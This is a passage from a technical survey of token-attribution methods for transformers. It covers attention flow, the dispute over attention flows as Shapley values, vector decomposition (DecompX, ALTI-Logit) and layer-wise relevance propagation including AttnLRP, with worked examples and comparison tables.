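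They considered the looseness useful. In the third layer of their six-layer model, flow had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the importance scores they obtained by blanking out one token at a time, against 0.51 for rollout. In the last layer, which is the one that matters for the prediction, flow had 0.70 and rollout 0.71. Flow correlated better with gradients in the last layer, at 0.61 against 0.54. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews, neither rule correlated usefully with the gradients (0.14 and 0.13).

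An input can contribute more than its flow score because maximum flow, like rollout, ignores which parts of a vector the next layer suppresses. If that layer passes only A's part of m1, then all of the 0.6 that o takes from m1 comes from A, which is more than A's flow of 0.5. Capacities also cannot be negative, so the flow network cannot represent evidence against an answer.

The score also doesn't depend on which answer the model gave. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) computed flows in a RoBERTa model trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. The model labelled "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji at the end changed the label to positive, with a probability of 0.59, but the flow still ranked "killer" first among the words and gave little to the emoji. When Metzger and colleagues built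 a separate network for each attention head, they found that some heads had the largest possible flow, 1.0, from the emoji, and that averaging over heads had hidden this. But a single-head network assumes that each head takes input only from the same-numbered head in the layer below, and they warn that transformers don't work this way.

### What it costs

According to Abnar and Zuidema, attention flow takes on the order of $d^2 n^4$ steps for a model with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, while rollout takes on the order of $d\,n^2$. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the number of steps by 16 for attention flow and by 4 for rollout.

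Attention flow is much slower than rollout in practice. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) timed several attribution rules on language models with up to 36 layers and prompts of no more than about 300 tokens. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rollout took about 0.1 milliseconds to score all the tokens of a prompt, while attention flow, which they solved once for each token, took about 73 seconds.

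Shrinking the network first can save time. Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping some inner layers, averaging several layers into one, or merging the fragments of a word into a single node. *FlowPrune* uses the min-cut theorem to find attention links and whole layers that hardly affect the flow, removes them, and runs the algorithm on what remains. On the language model LLaMA and the image-and-text model LLaVA, the flows in the pruned networks were close to the original ones, and the most influential tokens were mostly the same.

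### Early tokens in text generators

The causal mask of a text generator biases attention flow towards the start of the text, as it does rollout. Jin and colleagues show how this happens when every link has the same capacity c. Let the input be at position s and the answer at position t, in a model with at least two layers. In the first layer, the input can send c to each of the $t - s + 1$ positions from s to t. Each of these can hold the amount until the last layer and then pass it to t. The routes have no links in common, so together they carry

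$$c\,(t - s + 1).$$

The links from the input to these positions form a cut of exactly this capacity, so no larger flow exists. The score grows in proportion to the distance from the answer, even though the links carry no information about the words.

In real models the weights differ, but each row still sums to one, which gives a second bound. Only positions from s onwards can hold information from s, so the flow from s cannot exceed the total weight that the answer position gives to positions s to t in the last layer. This total can only shrink as s moves towards the answer.

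In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions, Jin and colleagues found that the flow equals this bound. A token's score is then a running total of last-layer attention weights, and the lower layers don't affect it. Across three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested tokens strictly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In Llama 3.2, the rank correlation between attention flow and closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55.

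Abnar and Zuidema suggested a normalization for text generators. Metzger and colleagues turned it into a requirement they call positional independence: if all links had the same capacity, every input should get the same score. By the calculation above, dividing each flow by the number of positions from the input to the last position meets this requirement.

The formula that Metzger and colleagues print does not correct for the input token's position. For input m, predicted token n and O tokens in total, their divisor is $1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$. The m's cancel, leaving $1 + O - n$, which is the same for every input, so the division does not change the ranking. They report that in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a dialogue model, the first token contributed the most flow regardless of the text. They attribute this to a bias in the models' attention, but an uncorrected position effect would produce the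 same pattern.

Even the right divisor removes the effect only under its own assumption of equal capacities. For the previous section's three tokens with equal attention and a residual weight of one half, the scores for the last position after 12 layers are:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Attention flow | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Attention flow, divided by the number of positions | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

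Attention flow has a much milder position bias than rollout here, and adding layers would not change it, because the last layer limits the flow. But the correction overshoots and favours the latest token, because the residual connection gives the link from each position to itself more capacity than the other links, which the divisor does not account for. Without the residual connection, the three corrected scores would all be one third.

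For the Qwen3 model whose flow equals the last-layer bound, the corrected score would be the average last-layer weight on all positions from the input to the answer. This score still gives little information about the input itself. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected flow, so it is not known how well a corrected flow would predict a token's influence in these models.

They did test a score that doesn't add up routes. This score, the widest path, rates a token by its best single route, where each route is measured by its narrowest link. On two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, they replaced individual tokens with others of the same kind and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer shifted. The rank correlation with these shifts was 0.49 and 0.61 for the widest path, and −0.13 and 0.00 for attention flow. The widest path was also almost unrelated to position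 (0.07 and 0.03). Both scores use the same capacities, so the position effect comes from adding up parallel routes, of which early tokens have more.

### One flow for each input, or one for all

The scores so far come from computing the maximum flow from each input separately. The value of a maximum flow is unique even when several routings achieve it, so these scores are well defined, but they can't be added to score a group of inputs. B and C score 0.6 and 0.7, yet when both are sources at once, only 0.9 reaches o, with 0.5 passing through m1 and 0.2 through each of m2 and m3. Scoring a whole sentence, or a word that the model has split into several tokens, therefore requires computing a new flow from the group.

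The alternative is a joint flow. One adds an extra source with a link to every input, computes a single maximum flow, and reads off how much passes through each input. In the worked network the joint flow has a value of 1.0, the total capacity of the links into o. But its division among the inputs is not unique. The link from m1 to o needs 0.6, which can come from A (up to 0.5), B (up to 0.2) and C (up to 0.3). The links from m2 and m3 need 0.2 each, and B or C can supply all of it. The following splits all have the maximum value:

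| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution without B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A solution without C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rollout's path weights | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Possible range | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.7 |

An algorithm may return any of the maximum joint flows, and the order in which it tries the paths can decide whether B is the most important input or irrelevant. Rollout's scores appear in the table because rollout is always one of these flows when the rows of the layer maps sum to one and there is a single output. Under those conditions, the path weights of all inputs together never exceed a link's capacity, and they exactly fill the links into the output. Maximizing the joint flow does not determine how the total is divided among the inputs, which rollout's assumption of proportions would settle.

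*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) checked how often this matters by comparing two forms of the same network, the second with the source and sink exchanged and all links reversed. The two forms always had the same maximum value, but the algorithm returned different flows for every combination of text length and number of layers tested, and different token attributions for every sentence tested.

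Generalized Attention Flow starts from one of three layer maps, each averaged over heads: the attention weights, the positive part of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, or the positive part of weight times gradient. The third is the map that Chefer and colleagues multiply. None of the three includes the residual connection. The network has one node per token at each level, plus a source linked to every position at one end and a sink linked to every position at the other. These added links each have a capacity equal to the number of tokens, which is meant to be too large to restrict the flow. Because every position in the top layer is linked this way, the attributions concern that layer as a whole, not one output position such as [CLS].

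To single out one solution, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a link comes close to being empty or full. If F is the value of the flow and $u_e$ the capacity of link e, the method minimizes

$$-F - \mu \sum_e \bigl[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\bigr]$$

over all flows that satisfy conservation, where μ is a small positive number. The penalty makes the function strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, and as μ shrinks, F approaches the maximum flow. With the barrier, both forms of the network gave the same attributions. The version with weights times gradients also did best on most of their deletion tests, although it differs from plain attention flow in its layer maps as well as in the barrier.

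On the worked network, a barrier with μ close to zero gives A about 0.32, B about 0.29 and C about 0.39. The barrier produces this split by penalizing links that are nearly empty or nearly full, and nothing in a transformer corresponds to that penalty. The split also depends on the added links. If we leave the ones from the extra source out of the penalty, about 0.01 moves from B to C. The barrier makes the answer reproducible, but it adds no evidence about how much of the output came from B.

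### The Shapley dispute

Much of the theoretical case for attention flow rests on a claim from game theory. A cooperative game has a set of players and a payoff v(S) for every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. The Shapley value divides the payoff of the full group. Let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over all n! possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[\, v(\text{players before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{players before } i) \,\bigr].$$

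This is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the full payoff (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets zero (the null-player condition). A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game (additivity).

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flows are Shapley values and so inherit these guarantees. Their proof runs as follows:

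1. The players are nodes in the same layer, such as the input tokens. A coalition's payoff is the value of the flow when only its members may carry any.
2. The algorithm computes the flow once, for the whole network, and does not compute it again for each coalition.
3. Players in the same layer have no links between them, so blocking one of them leaves the outflow of the others unchanged.
4. Each player therefore adds its own outflow to every coalition it joins. The average of these equal amounts is the outflow itself, which makes it the player's Shapley value.

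The dispute is about step 3. Suppose A sends 0.4 and B sends 0.6 in the joint flow. If we block B and recompute the flow, A and C together still deliver the full 1.0, because C takes over the capacity that B was using. Step 3 holds only if we keep the original flow fixed, as in step 2, and do not let the others use the freed capacity.

Metzger and colleagues make this objection with a smaller example. A third node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the only link from that node onwards also has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, but so can both together. The tokens aren't directly connected, but they share the capacity of the later link, so how much flow one adds depends on whether the other is already included. They also point out that a joint flow may give one token everything and the other nothing, which would violate symmetry because the two are interchangeable.

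Metzger and colleagues' own version computes a separate maximum flow for each token and defines the payoff of a coalition as the sum of its members' flows. Each token then adds its own flow to any coalition, so the result follows immediately, and they themselves call it trivial. But the payoff no longer measures a flow the network can carry. In their example, the two tokens have a joint payoff of 1.0, twice the capacity of the link they share.

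Game theorists who study flow networks define the payoff differently. In *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (2026), the payoff of a coalition is the maximum flow of the network that its members can form by themselves, so it has to be computed anew for each coalition. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) applies the Shapley value to games of this kind. Their players are links, but the same definition works for inputs if we treat each input's link from the extra source as a player. For the worked network, the two definitions of the payoff give:

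| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, computed anew | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sum of separate flows | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

With the payoff recomputed, A adds 0.5 when it joins first, which happens in two of the six orders. It adds 0.4 when it joins after B alone, 0.3 after C alone, and 0.1 in the two orders where it joins last. A's average over the six orders is 0.317, B's is also 0.317, and C's is 0.367. A and B therefore tie under this payoff, whereas rollout ranks A above B, separate flows rank B above A, and the barrier's split puts A slightly above B.

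Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different objection to the original proof. A given payoff has exactly one set of Shapley values, but a joint flow can be split in many ways, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had not defined a single set of attributions. The barrier removes this problem, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's proof that the new attributions are Shapley values repeats steps 2 and 3 almost unchanged. They argue that because the flow is computed once for the entire network, blocking one player does not affect the outflow of the others. They do not address competition further up the network.

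Their theorem is still correct because they define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in the one fixed flow. Each player therefore adds its own outflow to every coalition it joins, so step 3 is unnecessary.

The same reasoning turns any list of scores, even random numbers, into Shapley values. If we define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' rollout scores, then those scores (0.30, 0.24 and 0.46) are the Shapley values of that game. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values, but they assume a payoff in which the attention an absent token would have received goes to the remaining tokens. That assumption doesn't hold when the payoff is a plain sum. The fact that attention flow gives Shapley values is therefore no reason to prefer it to rollout.

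The four conditions also tell us little about the model when the payoff is a sum of flows. Under the null-player condition, a token with zero flow adds nothing to the total flow, but this does not show that it adds nothing to the prediction. The condition therefore does not support an inference that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest, that if a token has some flow at one layer and none at the next, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the label. They acknowledge that the total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, and suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. With a single output and rows that sum to one, however, the joint flow is always exactly 1, regardless of the model's confidence.

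Recomputing the payoff for each coalition would make the Shapley value more informative, because it would account for competition between inputs. It would also take a lot of computation. Three inputs need seven maximum flows, but a text of 58 tokens has about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ coalitions, so one would have to estimate the values from a random sample of orders. The result would still describe the network of attention weights. Shapley values describe the model's prediction only if the payoff is the model's output when it runs with only some of the tokens present.

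## Adding contributions as vectors carried through the model

Rollout and attention flow reduce each link between two positions to a single number before they combine the layers. Vector decomposition leaves that step until the end. It writes every representation as a sum of vectors, one for each input, and carries all of them through every layer:

$$x_i^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\,l}.$$

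Here $x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\,l}$ is the part of position i's representation after layer l that comes from input k, and N is the number of inputs. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token, so $x_{i \leftarrow i}^{\,0}$ is the whole vector and the other parts are zero. Each layer then updates all the parts, and they become scores only at the output.

The worked network shows how much this can matter. Let its inputs be two-dimensional vectors, with A = (0, 1) and B = C = (1, 0). The first layer map then gives m1 = 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.3C = (0.5, 0.5), while m2 and m3 both equal (1, 0). Let o attend to the three middle nodes with weights 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and let the second layer's matrix multiply the first coordinate by 1.6 and drop the second. Node o then receives 0.75 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 from m1 and 0.125 × 1.6 × 1 = 0.2 from each of m2 and m3. If we measure links by vector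 length, both layer maps are exactly the ones we have used so far. The attributions are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector decomposition | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A supplies half of m1, but that half lies entirely in the coordinate that the second layer drops. With these attention weights, doubling A's vector would not change o. Rollout still gives A a score of 0.30, even though every entry in both layer maps is correct. If the second layer passed on both coordinates unchanged, with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the three parts of o would have lengths 0.30, 0.24 and 0.46, which are rollout's scores.

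### How DecompX carries the vectors

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) works out this procedure for every component of an encoder such as BERT, including the classifier on top.

The attention block comes first. Multiplying by a weight and a matrix is a linear operation if we hold both fixed, so DecompX can apply it to each part separately and then collect the results by input:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W^h.$$

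The sum over j collects input k's contribution at each position that i attends to. The residual connection then adds the old part $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ to the new one. DecompX therefore doesn't have to assume how much of itself a position keeps, whereas rollout always sets that share at one half.

DecompX handles layer normalization much as GlobEnc does. It subtracts each part's mean from that part, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the complete vector.

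The feed-forward block is harder, because it applies a nonlinear function f to each of many intermediate numbers. Suppose one of these numbers is ζ, made up of parts $\zeta_k$ from the different inputs. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin that meets it at ζ:

$$\theta = \frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta_k \;\rightarrow\; \theta\,\zeta_k.$$

Every part gets the same slope, so the new parts add up to exactly f(ζ). For example, let f be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. (BERT uses a smoother function, GELU.) If two inputs contribute +3 and −2, ReLU leaves their sum at 1, and the parts stay at +3 and −2. If they contribute +3 and −4, the sum is −1, the output is 0, and both parts become 0. But without the second input the output would have been 3, so the decomposition misses that input's large effect. Modarressi and colleagues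 considered giving each part its own slope, which might capture more of the function's behaviour, but chose one slope for simplicity and an exact sum.

The biases, constants that the model adds at many points, belong to no input. DecompX can leave them out, but then the parts no longer add up to the representation. By default, it divides each bias vector b among the inputs with weights

$$\omega_k = \frac{\lvert b \cdot z_k \rvert}{\sum_{k'} \lvert b \cdot z_{k'} \rvert},$$

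where $z_k$ is input k's part just before the model adds the bias. A part receives more of the bias if it is long and lies along the same line. Modarressi and colleagues chose this formula after preliminary tests and acknowledge that others are possible.

Finally, the parts of the top [CLS] representation go through the classifier head in the same way as through a feed-forward block. This gives one number, which can be negative, for each input and class, and the numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class. In one example, BERT had to decide whether a first sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards a second, and it decided that the first implies the second. GlobEnc and ALTI, the two rollout-based methods from earlier, gave high scores to the words "or bolted". According to DecompX, these words mattered for the label "contradiction" and hardly at all for the label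 BERT chose.

Carrying the vectors takes more memory than multiplying the maps. A text of 58 tokens needs 58 × 58 = 3,364 vectors after each layer instead of 58, but the procedure produces attributions for every position and every class at once.

### The comparison with rollout

Modarressi and colleagues argue that rollout loses information whenever it reduces a vector to a single weight between layers. To test this, they masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of BERT's prediction fell, averaged over different proportions of masked tokens. A larger fall is better. In QNLI, the one new task here, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question.

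| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX without the classifier head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The full method did much better than both rollout-based methods on all four tasks. It also identified unimportant tokens well. Keeping only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest reduced accuracy on SST-2 by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the best rollout-based method.

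However, DecompX differs from GlobEnc in more ways than carrying vectors, so the fairest test of the composition rule compares the second row with the fourth. Both methods include the feed-forward blocks and use vector lengths, but one multiplies lengths from layer to layer and the other takes a length only at the top. Carrying vectors improved the result by 0.026 to 0.058 on three tasks and worsened it by 0.038 on SST-2. Adding the classifier head improved it by 0.073 to 0.339.

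Most of the advantage therefore came from the head. This still supports using vectors, because a classifier head needs a vector as input and rollout does not produce one. But it makes the headline figures weaker evidence that multiplying scalars between layers was the main fault in the older methods. ALTI, which does multiply them, beat DecompX without the head on two of the four tasks. One possible reason is that the length of a part at the top layer does not show whether it points in a direction that the classifier uses. These experiments date from 2023 and cover only BERT and RoBERTa on English classification tasks.

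### Adding up logits by layer: ALTI-Logit

In a text generator, the natural quantity to divide is the logit of the predicted token, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The logit is the product of the last representation $x_t^L$ and a vector $U_w$ that belongs to the token w. Because of the residual connections, $x_t^L$ is the original input vector plus everything that the blocks have added along the way. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to divide the logit by layer. Leaving out biases,

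$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_l o_t^l\, U_w + \sum_l \sum_j T^l_{tj}(x_j^{l-1})\, U_w,$$

where $o_t^l$ is what the feed-forward block of layer l adds, and $T^l_{tj}(x_j^{l-1})$ is the vector that its attention block brings from position j. Every term is a number of logits, positive or negative.

But the last group of terms belongs to positions, and by the middle of the model a position holds a mixture of tokens. The method, called ALTI-Logit, therefore multiplies the ALTI maps of all the layers below to estimate how much of each position comes from each token. It then divides each position's logits among the tokens in those proportions. In the paper's example, one position adds 10 logits to the prediction "time" and another adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

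This final step is rollout, and it has the weakness shown in the two-dimensional example. If "upon" contributes nothing in the direction that favours "time", its true share of the 10 logits is zero, but ALTI-Logit still gives it 5.

ALTI-Logit also doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward blocks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method assigns whatever a feed-forward block adds directly to the logit to that block, rather than to the input tokens. The token scores therefore add up to the logit only when the feed-forward terms are included.

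Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammar. If a model writes "has" instead of "have", the attribution for the difference between the two logits should fall on the verb's subject. They scored each explanation as one divided by the rank of the first correct token, so a score of 1 means the subject always ranks first. ALTI-Logit did better than methods based on gradients or on deleting tokens. Its advantage over a simpler version that ignores mixing between positions was clearest when the subject was far from the verb, which is some evidence that the rollout step helps. But Arras and colleagues found an error in the verb test, which had treated the first subject as the correct one even when it belonged to another verb. On their corrected data, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 for GPT-2 small, compared with about 0.60 in the original paper.

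### Relevance propagation: the same accounts from the top down

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output and works down. The output's value is its relevance. Each unit i then divides its relevance $R_i$ among the units j below it in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i,$$

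where $x_j$ is the value of unit j and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from j to i. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The fractions for each i add up to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. This is the conservation rule, and it gives LRP completeness: the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output.

In the two-dimensional version of the worked network, o starts with a relevance of 1 and passes 0.6 to m1 and 0.2 each to m2 and m3. All of m1's 0.6 goes to its first coordinate, because the second contributed nothing. That coordinate came from B and C in the ratio 2 to 3, so B receives 0.24 and C receives 0.36. B receives another 0.12 from m2 and m3 together, and C receives 0.28. The totals are 0, 0.36 and 0.64, as before.

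Once we fix the attention weights, the standard deviations and the slopes of the nonlinear functions, the whole model is a linear function of its inputs. Carrying parts upwards and passing relevance downwards then multiply the same numbers in opposite orders, so DecompX and LRP with these fixed quantities give the same scores, apart from how they treat biases. Sarpong and Commey list a related result that basic LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input on ReLU networks without biases. In practice, the two methods differ in computation, as LRP scores all the inputs for one output in a single backward pass but needs another pass for each additional output.

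Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed why a transformer needs these fixed quantities. Multiplying ordinary gradients by inputs breaks conservation in layer normalization and in attention heads. Doubling the length of the input vector to layer normalization hardly changes the output, so the gradient along the input is almost zero and nearly all the relevance disappears. In an attention head, the total relevance can grow or shrink because the attention weights change along with the vectors they multiply. Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization as constants when computing the gradient, which takes only a small change to the code.

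### Holding the attention weights fixed

As with rollout, holding the attention weights fixed leaves out a token's effect on where other positions attend. Suppose a text gives the ages of two people and then asks how old Maria is. The name in the question determines where an attention head attends, and the number supplies the information the head passes on. With fixed weights, the head's entire contribution is attributed to the number and none of it to the name in the question. Ali and colleagues themselves note that the query, the representation used to determine where to attend, receives zero relevance through the weights. It can still receive some by other routes, such as the residual connection.

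In its simplest form, the problem concerns a product p·v, where p is an attention weight and v is a value. Let p = 0.9 and v = 2, so the output is 1.8. If the head had no preference between two tokens, p would be 0.5 and the output would be 1.0. Whatever moved p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raised the output by 0.8. Here are three ways to divide the 1.8:

| | Credit to v | Credit to p |
|---|---|---|
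| Hold p fixed | 1.8 | 0 |
| Equal halves | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start from p = 0.5 and v = 0, and average over both orders of change | 1.4 | 0.4 |

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) divide the credit for a product equally between its two factors. They derive this division from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so the factors are interchangeable and get equal shares. Integrating gradients along a straight path from zero also gives halves. The third division differs because its baseline is an indifferent head rather than a weight of zero.

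AttnLRP then has to pass p's half back through the softmax, the function that turns a head's matching scores into weights that sum to one. If $s_i$ is the i-th weight and $u_i$ the matching score behind it, the rule is

$$R(u_i) = u_i \Bigl( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Bigr).$$

This rule does not conserve relevance. In the example, if the other token's value is zero, only about 0.2 of p's 0.9 reaches the matching scores, and the remaining 0.7 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax gives every token a positive weight even when all its inputs are zero. They treat that default as a hidden bias, which absorbs the relevance that cannot be attributed to any input. After this step, v has 0.9 and the matching scores have 0.2, so the result is closer to the first row of the table than an equal split would be.

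Their experiments compared the two treatments of attention with rollout and with the gradient-weighted product of Chefer and colleagues. For the first three rows, they removed tokens or patches in order of attribution, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. The last two rows give the share of questions for which the highest-ranked token lay in the correct answer. ViT-B-16 is an image classifier, and the other models are language models.

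| | Rollout | Gradient-weighted product | LRP, fixed attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1.31 | 2.60 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | −0.64 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | −3.49 | 9.79 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Fixing the attention weights made little difference in the image model and in Flan-T5 but a large difference in Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues connect this with Mixtral's additional nonlinear parts, including a softmax that selects which of several feed-forward blocks process each token. In the image model, the choice of rule for linear layers mattered far more. Fixed-attention LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule and 6.06 with a rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total.

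AttnLRP did no better than fixed attention in later tests. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares each token's attribution with the effect of removing that token from a text that BERT classified. On the SST film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with fixed attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, and rollout's were 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. Holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and later layers. The researchers suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule lowers its correlation, because the rule relies on how the weights respond to small changes and removing a token is a large change.

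Removing one token at a time is an imperfect reference, though. Modarressi and colleagues point out that deleting either adjective from "The movie was great and amusing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, so both may appear unimportant.

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on their corrected grammar data, using the same score as Ferrando and colleagues:

| | ALTI-Logit | LRP, fixed attention | AttnLRP |
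|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Fixed attention did better than AttnLRP in both GPT-2 models and worse in the other three. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have largely similar components. The test also assumes that a model that chooses the right verb form uses the subject to do so, which is plausible but not certain for every sentence.

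More recent work is also divided. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend relevance propagation to image models that progressively merge patches. They hold attention fixed because this preserved 0.82 of the relevance in their tests, while AttnLRP's softmax rule preserved 0.29. They accept that AttnLRP's rule was better at placing relevance on the object in a standard image model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE as another recent method that holds the attention weights fixed. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), the choice hardly mattered for one model of how cells respond to interventions. The rankings from AttnLRP and fixed attention correlated at 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 across all cells.

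Fixed attention is therefore an approximation whose error depends on the model and the task. It should be most harmful when the important part of the computation is choosing which tokens to attend to, as in the question about Maria's age. Each version needs only one backward pass, so a user can run both and compare them. A large difference would show that the attribution depends on how the method treats the attention weights, but not which version is right.

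Among the other successors, *Revisiting LRP* (2025) observes that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the model's encoding of token positions. They therefore lost the relevance that belongs to a token's position, which broke conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the graph of basic operations that machine-learning software already builds to compute gradients, so the method does not depend on a particular architecture.

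### What completeness guarantees

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the logit. If a token receives 1.5 and the logit is 6, the method has assigned a quarter of the logit to that token. We can add token scores to get the contribution of a word or a sentence, which attention flow does not allow. To find programming errors, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all of a model's biases to zero and checking that the relevance adds up to the logit.

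But completeness constrains only the total, so we can move any amount of attribution from one token to another without violating it. All three divisions of 1.8 in the p·v example are complete. An attribution that gives each of N tokens an equal share of the output, regardless of how the model works, is also complete.

DecompX's scores can lose completeness without doing worse on a deletion test. The scores add up to the model's output only when the biases are divided among the inputs, but leaving the biases out gave a slightly larger fall in probability on SST-2 (0.635 against 0.627). Modarressi and colleagues value the biases mainly because they set the zero point, and so determine which tokens get positive or negative scores. If so, a token's sign can depend on the formula used to divide the biases, and more than one formula makes the scores add up.

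Enforcing conservation can make an attribution unusable. Achtibat and colleagues tried two older softmax rules that pass on all the relevance, including the share that AttnLRP leaves with the hidden bias. On a question about Mount Everest, AttnLRP and fixed-attention LRP gave scores between −4 and 4, while the older rules gave scores from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ that looked like random noise. Such rules can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and the next step down then divides that relevance by zero plus a tiny constant. Failing to conserve relevance is harder to notice. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to several patch-merging image models, the relevance in deep layers fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large, but the resulting maps still highlighted the right objects.

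The total may include an amount that is irrelevant to the prediction. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged, but a complete attribution of one logit must then add up to 5 more. Attributing the difference between two logits, as in the "has" and "have" test, removes this constant.

A method that conserves relevance can still give different attributions for the same function. You et al. take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which makes 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each multiplication equally between its two factors. If a program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, $x_3$ gets a relevance of 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the 12. Dividing the product among all three factors at once would give each of them 8. You et al. also built two small attention networks without a softmax that had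 identical weights and outputs and differed only in the order in which they multiplied their matrices. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 rather than 1.

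## Adding up one map per layer

Map summation is also additive, but it carries nothing from one layer to the next. It scores the positions separately in each layer and then adds up each position's scores, whereas vector decomposition follows each input's vector through the whole model and turns it into a score at the end. If position 5 scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 in a three-layer model, map summation gives the fifth token an attribution of 0.7, regardless of what information position 5 held by the third layer.

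### What the sum leaves out of the product

Multiplying out the brackets shows how the sum relates to the product. Suppose each layer consists of the residual connection, written as the identity matrix $I$, plus a map $\bar{A}$ of what attention moves. Two layers then give

$$(I + \bar{A}_2)(I + \bar{A}_1) = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1.$$

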